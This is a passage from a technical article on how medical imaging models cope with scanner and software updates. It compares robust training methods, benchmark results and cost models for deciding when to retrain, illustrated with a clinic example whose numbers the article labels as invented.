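The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, similarly requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. A change made after the system goes on sale counts as one if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The Act exempts changes to systems that continue to learn in use if the provider determined those changes in advance and described them in the technical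 documentation.

Under the Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the legal obligations of its provider. A hospital that repairs a purchased model by fine-tuning it on its own scans could therefore become responsible for the model's documentation, risk management and conformity assessment. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

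### The next shift

After retraining, the source distribution includes data from both the old and the new equipment. The developer can hold out part of these data, or cross-validate on them, to get a good estimate of how the new version does on both. But all the data still come from before the next change, so the two-distributions argument applies again. Moorfields could not tell from the 3.4% error rate on Heidelberg scans how the system would do on Zeiss scans, for which the team needed another test and another round of retraining.

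A plan approved in advance can shorten each round of retraining, but the model still needs new labels. Some mammography software versions remain in use for a year or two. If gathering labels, retraining and testing take most of that time, the repaired model may be ready shortly before the next update makes its test results out of date.

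## Models built to withstand a shift without retraining

A robust model would avoid this cycle because it would perform as well after an update as before, without new labels or weights. No model can withstand every shift. For example, an update could erase small lesions from the images. Every method for building a robust model therefore assumes that future shifts will leave something unchanged.

### More hospitals and randomly altered images

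The most direct method is to train on images from many hospitals, scanners and software versions. If only one hospital in 20 has a scanner that marks the images of sick patients, the mark doesn't help identify sick patients at the other 19, so relying on it does little to improve the network's predictions across the collection. The method assumes that the next domain will resemble those in the collection, as if drawn from the same pool. A software version that changes images in a way no earlier version did would violate this assumption.

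Even training on hundreds of domains may not prepare a model for a new one. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) brings together ten datasets with shifts from real applications. One contains photographs from 323 wildlife cameras. Networks trained on some of the cameras had a macro F1 score, which gives every species equal weight, of 47.0 out of 100 on held-out photographs from the same cameras and 31.0 on photographs from new ones. Adding data from the right domain can help a lot. Networks trained to find heads of wheat in European fields were 49.6% accurate on North American fields, and 63.3% accurate when some of the training images came from those fields.

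A developer without access to more scanners can imitate them through augmentation, which means randomly altering the training images while keeping their labels. For example, the developer could multiply the contrast of each mammogram by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2 every time the network trains on it. If an update later raises the contrast by 10%, the new images will be within the range the network trained on.

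In pathology, developers often vary the colour of the training images. Laboratories stain tissue with two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), and the resulting shade differs from one laboratory to another. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) notes that *Camelyon*, the collection behind Camelyon17, includes images from one hospital that are markedly more purple than those from another. In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) still call sensitivity to staining a major barrier to deployment.

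Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, describe augmentation as removing features, because the more a developer varies a property, the less the network can use it. This helps if the next shift will change that property, but does harm if the property helps with the diagnosis, as the shade of a stain might. In the study by Guo and colleagues, random noise lowered performance on both familiar and unfamiliar scanners. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, had more success with strong augmentation of microscope slides. They used it to train a small set of added weights, after which models showed fewer signs of information specific to one dataset.

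### Penalties for features that vary between domains

With data from several domains, a developer can also look for features that behave the same way in all of them. The training objective then has two parts:

average loss + c × (difference between domains),

where c sets the strength of the penalty. A method called CORAL measures the difference by comparing the averages and covariances of the network's features in each domain. Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, instead penalises features for which the best last layer differs between domains.

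In the coloured-digit example, colour predicted the label better than shape did on average across the training sets, so ordinary training would favour colour. A strong enough IRM penalty would favour shape, because only shape had the same relation to the label in both sets.

This approach depends on the assumption that features that were stable across the training domains will stay stable. If every hospital in the training data used the same model of scanner, which left a mark on its images, the mark would look stable until an update removed it.

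The penalty can also remove useful features. At the pneumonia rates in the study by Zech and colleagues, a perfect detector that outputs 1 for pneumonia and 0 otherwise would average 0.342 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.012 on the NIH images. Penalizing the difference between these averages would push the network away from the correct answers.

### Minimising the worst domain's error

Ordinary training, which researchers call empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average loss over all n training images. If n_d of them come from domain d, and R_d(f) is the model's average loss on those images, the objective is

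minimise over f: Σ_d (n_d/n) R_d(f).

A domain with few images has little influence on this sum. Worst-domain training, or group distributionally robust optimisation, ignores the sizes of the domains:

minimise over f: max_d R_d(f).

During training, the algorithm increases the weight of the domains with larger errors. Suppose a developer has 900 images from scanner A and 100 from scanner B, and training could produce either of two models.

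| Model | Error on scanner A | Error on scanner B | Average over the 1,000 images | Worst scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 40% | 8.5% | 40% |
| Second | 10% | 12% | 10.2% | 12% |

Ordinary training would select the first model, and worst-domain training would select the second. The first is better for a hospital that uses only scanner A, where it makes half as many mistakes as the second. The second is better once more than about 15% of the images come from scanner B. At a hospital that uses the scanners equally, the first model's error rate would be 22.5% and the second's would be 11%.

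If each scanner's images stay as they were, the second model's expected error can't exceed 12% for any mix of A and B. This guarantee doesn't cover scanner C, or scanner A after a software update. The method assumes that a future shift will only change the proportions of domains already in the developer's data.

A large network can fit every training image perfectly. Its training error is then zero on both scanners, so the two objectives no longer distinguish between models. Worst-domain training makes a difference in that case only if the developer limits how closely the network fits the data.

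### How the methods did against ordinary training in 2020

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of such methods but had tested them with different networks, datasets and ways of choosing the settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test called DomainBed and used it to compare ordinary training with eight alternatives on seven image datasets. They measured accuracy on each domain after training on the others, and tried 20 random choices of settings for every method. They ran the study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

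They also compared three ways of choosing among the 20 settings. The table shows the accuracy on new domains, averaged over the seven datasets.

| Images used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | Best of the eight alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 63.8% | 64.7% (a method that matches feature distributions) |
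| Images from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.4% (the same method) |

No alternative beat ordinary training by as much as one percentage point on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's version of ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the datasets. They suspect this was due to its larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and acknowledge that the same changes might improve other methods.

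Choosing settings by leaving out a domain gave worse results than using ordinary held-out images. This seems to contradict the case for grouped validation, but most of the gap comes from the coloured digits. Without them, ordinary training averages 69.5% with ordinary held-out images and 68.7% with a left-out domain. Koh and colleagues found that choosing models on images from new domains worked at least as well in *WILDS*, whose datasets tend to have many more domains.

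The coloured digits also show a practical problem with penalties. When the researchers chose settings on held-out images from the training domains, IRM reached 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. When they used images from the test domain, IRM reached 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. The penalty could therefore reduce reliance on colour, but the researchers needed images from after the shift to find the right settings.

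Koh and colleagues obtained similar results on real shifts.

| Data after the shift, and the measure | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Worst-domain training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour slides from a new hospital (accuracy) | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras (macro F1) | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Later satellite images (accuracy in the worst region) | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
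| Online comments (accuracy for the worst group) | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

The tumour results varied by 6 to 8 points between training runs, so the small gap there between ordinary and worst-domain training is weak evidence that either is better. Ordinary training reached 93.2% accuracy on held-out slides from the training hospitals, and none of the methods came close to that on slides from other hospitals.

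Worst-domain training clearly helped only with recognising toxic online comments, where the groups were comments that mention particular demographics. All of these groups appeared in the training data, so the assumption behind the method held. CORAL and IRM also improved results on this task, but because the researchers had increased the share of the rarest groups in the data when training with these methods.

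These benchmarks may understate what the methods can do. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the old cues often still work in the test data, in which case removing them would improve results little. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also note that every method, including ordinary training, relies on an assumption that a developer cannot test in advance.

### Five measures of reliability and 521 models

A later study compared a wider range of methods, including pre-training, in which a network learns general features from a broad collection of data before the developer fine-tunes it for the task. The assumption is that these features will still be useful after future shifts, without the developer having to name them.

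Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, analysed 234 existing models and trained another 287 at Stanford. The models identified animals in wildlife photographs, land use in satellite images or tumours in Camelyon17 slides. The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 on five measures and averaged them into an overall score:

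- accuracy on data like the training data
- robustness to distribution shift, as the ratio of accuracy after a shift to accuracy before it, averaged over two real shifts and one artificial corruption
- resistance to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to cause errors
- calibration, on both familiar and shifted images
- the ability to recognise images unlike those it was trained for

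The measures were mostly unrelated, so improving one did not ensure improvement in the others. Held-out accuracy predicted accuracy under a shift better than accuracy under a different shift did. Methods that used domain labels during training, including IRM and worst-domain training, did not consistently improve robustness to shift.

Three changes each improved several measures at once. Combining the outputs of up to five models raised the best overall score by 0.12 on average across the tasks. Augmentation and fine-tuning a pre-trained model each raised it by about 0.08. These figures compare the best model of each kind, which favours methods with more models to choose from. The researchers also picked many of the training settings at random.

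CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, funded the study and reported in a summary that most changes improved only one measure, while pre-training improved all the robustness measures but slightly reduced accuracy on data like the training data. The paper's results are more mixed. On the satellite images and tumour slides, pre-training improved every measure, including accuracy on familiar data, except resistance to adversarial attacks, which fell sharply on the tumour slides. On those two tasks, only two of the five pre-trained network designs showed a significant improvement in robustness to shift.

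The summary also differs from the paper on augmentation. CSET reports no clear improvement in calibration, whereas Corso and colleagues report that calibration improved the most.

### Foundation models for microscope slides

Pre-training has expanded greatly since the Stanford study. Pathology now has foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained on up to millions of slides. Developers adapt them to tasks such as detecting cancer or predicting a genetic mutation. In *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) tested 20 of these models on the PathoROB benchmark. It covers 28 biological classes, such as types of tissue or cancer, from 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026).

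Its main measure, the robustness index, compares the influence of biology with that of the hospital. For each small patch of a slide, the researchers find the patches with the most similar features. SO is the number of these that show the same class but come from another hospital, and OS is the number that show a different class but come from the same hospital. The index is

SO / (SO + OS).

With 80 of the first kind and 20 of the second, the index is 0.8. A value of 1 would mean that patches from the same hospital never appear similar when their biology differs. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports values from 0.463 to 0.877 for the 20 models.

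Kömen and colleagues found that low scores were associated with worse performance at other hospitals and potentially dangerous errors. An earlier study of ten models, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), attributed errors in classifying cancer types to images of other classes from the same centre. For example, a model might classify a tumour as healthy tissue because the tumour's features most resemble those of healthy slides from the same laboratory. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that researchers could predict the hospital from the features of nine of those models with 93–99% accuracy.

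Standardising the stain colours and adjusting the features for differences between hospitals reduced these problems but did not remove them. Kömen and colleagues point out that pre-training without labels teaches a network to capture any difference between images, including those between scanners.

Another approach is to train a network on comparisons of the same tissue under different conditions. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, found scanner bias in five foundation models and reduced it by adding such comparisons to training for a specific task. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) used a method called SPECTRA to apply the idea to the foundation models themselves, so that developers could use the resulting models for any task.

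1. Take slides of 46 types of human tissue, prepared with 13 staining protocols and scanned on seven scanners. Leave out three stains and two scanners for testing.
2. At each training step, choose two combinations of scanner and stain, and 900 locations in the tissue.
3. Adjust the network so that a patch's features become more similar to those of the same location under the other combination, and less similar to those of the other 899 locations.

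All 900 candidates in step 3 come from the same scanner and stain, so the network can't find the match by recognising the equipment. The training needed no diagnoses and changed only a set of added weights, equal to less than 5% of the network's own.

SPECTRA raised the robustness index of all seven models in the study, from 0.470–0.861 to 0.836–0.909. The higher scores are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same benchmark to decide when to stop training. In a second test, the networks had to match a patch to the one from the same location among 256 candidates, using combinations with at least one scanner or stain left out of training. Their success rates rose from 75–98% to over 99% across scanners, and from 56–83% to 88–93% across stains. The tissue itself had appeared in training, so the test covered new equipment but not new patients.

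The two tests rank the original seven models differently. H-optimus-0 was the best at matching tissue across scanners (98%) but third on the robustness index, while Virchow2 was first on the index and fifth at matching. The rank correlation across all seven is −0.29, which is compatible with no relation given so few models. A hospital that chose a foundation model for its robustness to scanners would therefore have little assurance that the model was also robust to other differences between hospitals.

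### Whether broad pre-training makes unforeseen shifts rare

Pre-training on broad data could protect a model against changes that nobody had planned for, and the protection would grow with the collection. The best argument for this is that whether a new scanner causes a shift depends on the data the model has already learned from. If pre-training covered slides from a thousand laboratories, some of them probably resemble the new scanner's images, even if the developer has never heard of that scanner.

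Several results support building models to withstand a shift without retraining. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and robustness across the 20 pathology models. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, which used controlled staining and scanning of soft tissue tumours, some foundation models were robust, especially after training that included a few slides with varied stains. SPECTRA's improvements extended to scanners it had not trained on. Some real shifts also cause no appreciable drop in performance. Koh and colleagues left several out of *WILDS* for this reason, so that collection can't show how common harmful shifts are.

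A large collection may still lack variety. The SPECTRA paper notes that most leading pathology models were trained on private slides from a single institution or a few health systems. It also describes a controlled study of identical slides scanned on different scanners. Neither model size nor the scale of pre-training reliably predicted robustness, and calibration changed with the scanner even where the AUC stayed largely stable. A hospital with a fixed threshold could therefore have the same problem as Grampian, even if the model ranks patients well.

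A more basic problem is that, even after broad pre-training, a developer fits the final model to labelled images from particular hospitals. If most of the labelled cancers come from one scanner, and the foundation model's features reveal which scanner took an image, the final model can learn to associate that scanner with cancer, as the pneumonia networks learned to associate hospitals with pneumonia. Pre-training on images from a thousand other laboratories would not remove that association, and could make the scanner easier to recognise.

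Pre-training data also come only from existing equipment, so the two-distributions argument still applies to future updates. There is good evidence that broad pre-training often makes shifts less harmful, but much weaker evidence that it makes harmful shifts rare. The pathology studies compare hospitals, stains and scanners using existing slides, but measuring how often harmful shifts occur would require following deployed models through many updates.

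### What robustness costs

A robust model can be less accurate on the original equipment. In the two-scanner example, worst-domain training doubled the error on scanner A, and the hospital would face those extra errors every day, even if the share of scanner B never grew. A model can also lose accuracy without becoming more robust. IRM halved the score on wildlife photographs from new cameras. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, took about ten times as long as ordinary training in the Stanford study. It made the wildlife models more resistant to attacks but less accurate on familiar photographs and less robust to ordinary shifts.

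Models can improve on shifted data without losing accuracy on familiar data. Averaging the weights of CLIP before and after fine-tuning improved accuracy on both familiar and shifted images, and pre-training did the same on two of the three tasks in the Stanford study. SPECTRA's drawbacks were also small. The AUC on a set of 38 slide classification tasks rose for every model, although calibration got worse for several of them on another benchmark. Combining five models improves most measures, but a hospital then has to run all five on every image.

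A developer who fine-tunes someone else's foundation model avoids the cost of pre-training but may not know what data the model was trained on. A hospital that can't inspect the training set would have trouble judging whether images from a new scanner resemble anything in it. CSET also warns that such models can contain hidden security flaws.

Varied data may be the largest expense in building such a model for screening. The Scottish researchers added 35 cancers for one new software version. At Grampian's cancer rate, collecting that many from each of nine Hologic versions would take images from about 39,000 women, and the developer would still have no images from the tenth version.

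## Weighing retraining against robustness

Whether a robust model is worth its extra errors depends on how often the hospital would have to retrain an ordinary one. To compare the extra errors with the retraining, the hospital has to measure both in the same unit.

### The cost of errors plus the cost of retraining

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, add the cost of a model's errors over a period to the cost of each retraining. If the costs and the number of cases stay the same throughout, the expected total is

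C = eN(αr + Σ_t err(s_t, t)), with α = c/(eN).

- t is a time step, such as a month, and runs from 1 to T.
- N is the number of predictions the model makes each month.
- e is the cost of one error.
- c is the cost of one retraining, including labels, testing and approval.
- r is the number of retrainings.
- s_t is the month in which the developer last trained the model that is in use in month t.
- err(s_t, t) is that model's expected error rate in month t.

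The ratio α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a month wrong. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 cases a month, each error costs 1 unit and each retraining costs 1,500 units. Then α is 1.5, and a retraining has to prevent 1,500 errors to pay for itself.

Regol and colleagues also give an upper limit on r*, the number of retrainings in the cheapest schedule:

r* ≤ T − √(α/L).

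Here L is the largest difference in error rate, on the same data, between models trained in consecutive months. After r retrainings, one more can make the model at most T − r months fresher, and that model can be used for at most T − r months. The extra retraining therefore saves at most L(T − r)², in the same units as α, and it can't be worthwhile if this is less than α.

The limit is loose. If L is 10 percentage points, it allows the clinic up to 32 retrainings in 36 months. On one synthetic dataset, it ruled out retraining only when α was above 0.96, although the lowest-cost schedule had no retraining once α reached about 0.5. The formula can also be slightly too strict when retraining costs very little. If T is 1, it rules out every retraining that costs anything, even one that would clearly lower the total cost.

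### Forecasting when to retrain

The cheapest retraining schedule depends on future error rates, including those of models that don't exist yet. Regol and colleagues propose a method, UPF, that forecasts these rates from past ones.

1. Train a model on each of several past datasets and measure its error on that dataset and on later ones.
2. Fit a simple regression that predicts a model's error from its training date, the date of use, the gap between them and how much the average inputs have recently changed.
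3. Use these forecasts and their uncertainty to estimate the total cost of retraining now and of keeping the current model.
4. Compare the 95th percentiles of the two costs, and retrain if the one for retraining is lower.

Using a high percentile protects against optimistic forecasts. When the researchers used the median instead, costs rose on five of six datasets.

UPF was tested on seven datasets, including electricity prices, flight delays and wildlife photographs, against rules that retrain whenever a statistical test detects a shift. Over a range of retraining costs, UPF had a lower cost than the best of these rules on every dataset, by between 0.4% and 18%, and the lowest cost of any method on six. The table shows costs on the electricity data over eight time steps, in multiples of eN.

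| Rule | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost, α = 0.1 | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain at each detected shift (ADWIN, a common test) | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| UPF | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Cheapest schedule in hindsight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |

The detection rule retrained equally often in both cases because it doesn't account for the cost of retraining. UPF does, but a developer needs only a rough value for α. On the one dataset where the researchers tested this, the total cost rose by more than 1% only when the value was far off.

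UPF learns from earlier declines in performance, and in these experiments it started with seven past periods. If a hospital's machines have never had a harmful update, its records contain no such decline. When a harmful update did come, UPF would keep forecasting that the model will work until labels from after the update showed otherwise.

### Counting only the errors that come with age

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, use a narrower measure, the staleness cost. It estimates how many more errors a model makes on the current cases because the data have changed since its training. For a new case q, a model M and a set D of labelled examples (x, y), they calculate

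ψ(q, D, M) = average over D of sim(q, x) × loss(M(x), y),

where sim(q, x) is close to 1 if q and x are similar and close to 0 if they are very different. They add this up over all the new cases, first with the latest labelled data and then with the data from the time of training. The staleness cost is the first sum minus the second.

The similarity term avoids retraining that wouldn't help the model's users. In the paper's example, a firm predicts house prices for customers who ask only about mansions. If the price of studio apartments changes, the model gets worse on the new data, but retraining would hardly help these customers. The subtraction avoids retraining when the customers' questions have become harder but the market hasn't changed, since a new model would do no better.

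The CARA algorithm retrains when the staleness cost passes a threshold tuned on past data. On three real datasets, its total cost was 6–26% above that of the lowest-cost schedule in hindsight, compared with 57–286% for two rules based on shift detection. This comparison favours CARA because it measures cost with the same staleness estimate that CARA is designed to minimise. In the paper's results, CARA's threshold version was less accurate than the detection rule ADWIN on all three datasets and retrained more often on one of them, although the paper's summary claims better accuracy than the detection rules with fewer retrainings.

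A hospital choosing between an ordinary model and a robust one needs the full cost function, which includes the robust model's extra errors. The staleness cost leaves them out because they are there from the first day.

### How sure to be before retraining

A hospital often has to decide before it knows whether a harmful shift has happened. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, proposes retraining when

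P(shift) > cost of a needless change / cost of delay.

Suppose the clinic suspects, with 30 months to go, that a shift has raised the model's error rate by 10 percentage points. Retraining takes three months and costs 1,500 units. If the suspicion is right, the new model will prevent 100 errors a month for 27 months, or 2,700 errors. Retraining is therefore worthwhile if the probability that the suspicion is right is above 1,500/2,700, or about 56%.

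The result depends on what counts as the cost of delay. In a follow-up, Katz (2026), in *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt*, measures each mistake by how much worse it is than the right decision. Failing to retrain after a real shift then costs 2,700 − 1,500 = 1,200 units, and the threshold becomes

P(shift) > cost of a needless change / (cost of a needless change + cost of delay).

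This is 1,500/2,700, so the threshold is again 56%. But a clinic that used the 1,200 in the first formula would get a threshold of 125% and would never retrain, even if it were certain of the shift.

Both versions assume the clinic decides only once. In practice, the clinic can often wait a month for more labels, and Katz acknowledges that this option can change the threshold. In his simulations, which used a simple statistical model and synthetic data, retraining at a tuned threshold cost about 32% less on average than retraining on a tuned fixed schedule.

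*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) found the opposite for simpler triggers. In simulations with a sudden shift and a limited number of retrainings, retraining on a fixed schedule gave 70% accuracy after the shift, while two rules that reacted to rising errors gave 61–62%. One of these rules often used up its retrainings on random noise before the shift, and the other sometimes missed the shift. The models were linear and the labels arrived immediately. Dasari expects the reactive rules to do even worse when labels are late, as they are in cancer screening.

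### An invented comparison

The following example uses invented numbers to compare an ordinary model, A, with a robust one, B, at the clinic described above. The clinic has 1,000 cases a month for 36 months, and each error costs 1 unit.

Model A is wrong on 5% of cases. After a shift, it is wrong on 15% until the developer retrains it, which takes three months and costs 1,500 units. Model B is wrong on 7% of cases whether or not there is a shift.

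Without a shift, A makes 50 errors a month, or 1,800 over the whole period. Each shift adds 100 errors a month for three months, plus the cost of retraining, which comes to 1,800 units. With k shifts, the costs are

- A: 1,800 + 1,800k
- B: 36 × 70 = 2,520.

B costs 720 units more than A if nothing changes, but each shift adds 1,800 units more to A's cost than to B's. B is therefore cheaper if the clinic expects more than 720/1,800 = 0.4 shifts in the three years, or one every seven and a half years.

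This assumes that the clinic always retrains A. On these costs alone, it shouldn't retrain A if the shift comes in the last 18 months, because leaving A as it is would then cost less than the 1,800 units for a repair. If there is at most one shift and it is equally likely to come at any time, skipping these late repairs lowers the average cost of a shift to about 1,350 units. B is then cheaper only if the probability of a shift is above 53%.

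### If the robust model can fail too

Now suppose that B withstands a shift that harms A only with probability q, and that the clinic always retrains a model that fails. When B fails, its error rate rises to 15% for three months, which adds 240 errors, and retraining it costs the same 1,500 units. With one shift, the expected costs are

- A: 3,600
- B: 2,520 + 1,740(1 − q).

B is cheaper if q is above about 0.38. With λ expected shifts, it is cheaper if

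q > (12/λ − 1)/29.

| Expected shifts in 36 months (λ) | Expected cost of A | Lowest q at which B costs no more than A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2,250 | none, since B costs at least 2,520 |
| 0.5 | 2,700 | 79% |
| 1 | 3,600 | 38% |
| 2 | 5,400 | 17% |
| 3 | 7,200 | 10% |

Cross-validation can estimate the error rates of A (5%) and B (7%), and the clinic can work out the price of retraining from its accounts. But cross-validation on the developer's data would give the same estimates whether the vendor released no updates in the next three years or two harmful ones, so a developer who chose by cross-validated error alone would pick A in either case. With no updates, A is cheaper than B by 720 units. With two harmful updates, A costs 5,400 units, while B costs 2,520 if it withstands both and 6,000 if it withstands neither.

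The 15% error rate is also a guess about data from after the shift. It matters less here because most of the cost of a shift comes from retraining. If A's error rate rose to 25% instead, B would be cheaper above 0.34 expected shifts rather than 0.4, as long as B still withstood them all.

### Estimating the shift rate and q

Maintenance schedules and vendors' release histories can help estimate the shift rate. If a software version stays on a mammography machine for two years on average, the clinic should expect about 1.5 updates in 36 months. Katz suggests assuming a higher probability of a shift around known events, such as a product launch or a price change.

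The clinic needs to count only the harmful updates, because many do no harm. In a fraud detection dataset of 590,000 transactions, Dasari found that 190 of 428 input features had clearly shifted, yet the model's performance did not consistently fall. If one in four updates does harm, 1.5 updates give 0.375 expected harmful shifts, and A is slightly cheaper. If one in three does, the figure is 0.5, and B is cheaper if q is above 79%.

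A short history of updates provides too little data to measure a difference that small. Even if the last five updates were all harmless, the true share of harmful updates could be as high as 45% (the 95% upper confidence limit).

To estimate q, the developer needs labelled images from before and after past updates that harmed ordinary models. If B were tested on five such updates and withstood them all, q would be at least 55% with 95% confidence. That would be enough to justify B if the clinic expects one shift, but only if the next update is similar in kind to the earlier ones.

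That condition can fail if the next shift is larger than the one the developer prepared for. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) simulated a company that orders stock before it knows demand. The robust methods had to assume a size for the shift, and their total cost depended on that assumption. They still generally did better than ordinary training when the assumed shift was smaller than the real one.

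If another hospital has already installed the coming update, the clinic can get evidence about its effects by asking to have both models run on images from there. A clinic with several machines can also upgrade one first. In Grampian, the jump in recalls on the first upgraded machine could have been a warning for the next three.

### Costly misses and cheap recalibration

The next table shows the example with different costs, assuming that B withstands every shift. The last column is the second column divided by the third.

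| Change to the example | Extra cost of B over 36 months | Cost to A of each shift | B is cheaper above this many expected shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 720 | 1,800 | 0.40 |
| Every error costs 10 units | 7,200 | 4,500 | 1.6 |
| A missed diagnosis costs 100 units, and B's extra errors are all false alarms | 720 | 4,770 | 0.15 |
| A missed diagnosis costs 100 units, and 2 of B's 20 extra errors a month are missed diagnoses | 7,848 | 4,770 | 1.6 |
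| Recalibration repairs every shift | 720 | 200 | 3.6 |
| Recalibration repairs half of the shifts | 720 | 1,100 | 0.65 |

The second row shows that the robust model, B, is less attractive when errors are expensive, because it makes 20 extra errors every month, while A makes extra errors only for three months after a shift.

The kind of error each model makes matters more. In the third and fourth rows, 10 of the 100 extra errors that A makes each month after a shift are missed diagnoses. If B's extra errors are all false alarms, B is cheaper even when shifts are rare. If two of them each month are missed diagnoses, B is cheaper only if the clinic expects more than 1.6 shifts in three years. Cross-validated accuracy is the same in both cases, so the developer should report missed diagnoses and false alarms separately.

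In the last two rows, the clinic first tries to correct the scores without retraining. This takes one month, during which A makes 100 extra errors, and costs another 100 units. If the correction always works, A is almost certainly the better choice. If half of the shifts also damage the model's ranking of patients, the clinic has to retrain after those shifts anyway. Each of them then costs 2,000 units, including the failed correction, and the average across all shifts is 1,100.

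All these figures assume that the clinic notices a shift as soon as it starts. If noticing it takes three months longer, each shift in the original example costs A 2,100 units, and B is cheaper when the expected number of shifts is above 0.34.

### Using the options together

The clinic can combine these approaches. The calculation with q already combines two, since B's cost includes retraining when B fails. The clinic can also try recalibrating either model before retraining it, and a robust model needs recalibration or retraining less often.

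The clinic could also use A in normal times and keep B in reserve. Suppose a shift comes after 18 months, and the clinic detects it within one month and uses B for the remaining 17. The shift adds 100 errors in the first month and 20 a month after that, for a total cost of 2,240 units, compared with 2,520 for using B throughout and 3,600 for retraining A. If detection takes more than four and a half months, using B throughout costs less. The plan also requires that B withstand the shift, and the example leaves out the cost of developing, approving and monitoring two models.

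Giving a retraining policy more options does not guarantee a lower cost. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) tested a policy that can retrain a model, alert staff while keeping the current model, or roll back to the previous version if a new one does badly. They set the cost of an alert at 5% of the cost of retraining and that of a rollback at 20%. They had expected the policy to do at least about as well as simpler ones everywhere, but frequent retraining did better when the cost of retraining was low. At higher retraining costs, the policy beat all three alternatives (scheduled retraining, retraining at each detected shift, and doing nothing) on four of 13 data streams, each within a limited range of costs.

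Some of the safeguards in this policy worsened results. One required every new model to pass a trial on part of the cases before it could replace the old one. When a retraining cost no more than a single error, removing this trial improved the overall result on 11 of the 13 streams. A medical developer has less reason to skip the trial, because a retraining costs far more than one error and a bad new version can harm patients.
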